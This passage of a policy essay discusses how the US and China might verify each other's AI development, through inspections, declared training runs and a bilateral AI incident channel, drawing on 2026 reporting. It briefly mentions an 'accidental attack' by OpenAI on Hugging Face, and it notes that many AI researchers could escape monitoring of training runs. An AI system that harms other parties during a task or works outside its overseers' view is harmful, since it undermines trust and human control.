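The same judgement would arise over a suspicious data centre. In the earlier example, the chance of a recursion after one warning was 30%. If inspectors would find nine in ten recursions, a clean inspection would lower that chance to about 4%. This would satisfy a government with a threshold of 40%, but one whose fear of superintelligence had pushed its threshold down to 4% would still be undecided and could keep demanding inspections. It might also wonder whether the work had moved to another building. How well an inspection can protect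 an innocent state therefore depends heavily on how frightened the other side is.

Daley imagines a fairly demanding agreement for AI. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask for access if something did not match. The parties would settle beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would follow from it, so the treaty would include a standard of evidence. They would only have to give each other warning, not limit their AI.

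He argues that improving one part of such a system can make another part worse. Records detailed enough to reassure a rival may also reveal secrets or weak points. If the parties keep the records vague to protect themselves, they leave more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis would catch more violations but would also let each side learn more from the same records than the other meant to share.

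An intelligence recursion would also be hard to rule out, because thousands of artificial researchers could do much of their work without any single training run large enough to declare. The records might show that a company hadn't hidden a large run, but not who was directing its research. To find that out, inspectors would have to see how the company works from day to day, which is what it would least want to show them.

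Daley also says that verification cannot create an interest in restraint. His agreement depends on both sides believing that a small lead will not last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to give warning. But fear of a permanent lead also makes preventive attack tempting, so countries will probably find it easiest to agree on monitoring when an attack is least likely, which is a reason to set it up early.

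### The line between Washington and Beijing

An incident channel is much less ambitious than inspection. It lets one government tell another that something has gone wrong, or ask whether something has. It mainly reduces the risk that a government will mistake an accident, or an attack by a third party, for a hostile act by the other government.

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on AI's dangers in California in 2023. The follow-up in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. Attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

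On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. These were still plans. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

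Progress since then has been modest. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he announced that they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement would do little to prevent the mistakes considered here, since human leaders would be the ones who misread the evidence and ordered the attack. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would be on 27 November.

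Many details were still undecided in November. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, suggested that the two sides define serious loss of control, set deadlines for reporting it, and agree on consequences for failing to report. Shared definitions would be useful beyond the channel, because the two governments also have no agreed definition of an intelligence recursion.

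OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face shows how an incident channel between the US and China could backfire. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory and Beijing had called on 16 July, it would have received a quick, sincere denial that later proved wrong, which might have made it more suspicious. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. It would also help if officials could say that they did not yet know.

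A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to deny it and gain time. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, since a victim might have to share technical evidence with the country it suspects.

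The government in the invented case would find the channel less useful than would a government whose laboratory had just been hacked. It is suspicious of a building where nothing has visibly gone wrong, so there may be no incident to report. It could still use the channel to ask about the electricity, but the rival would not have to answer or let anyone check.
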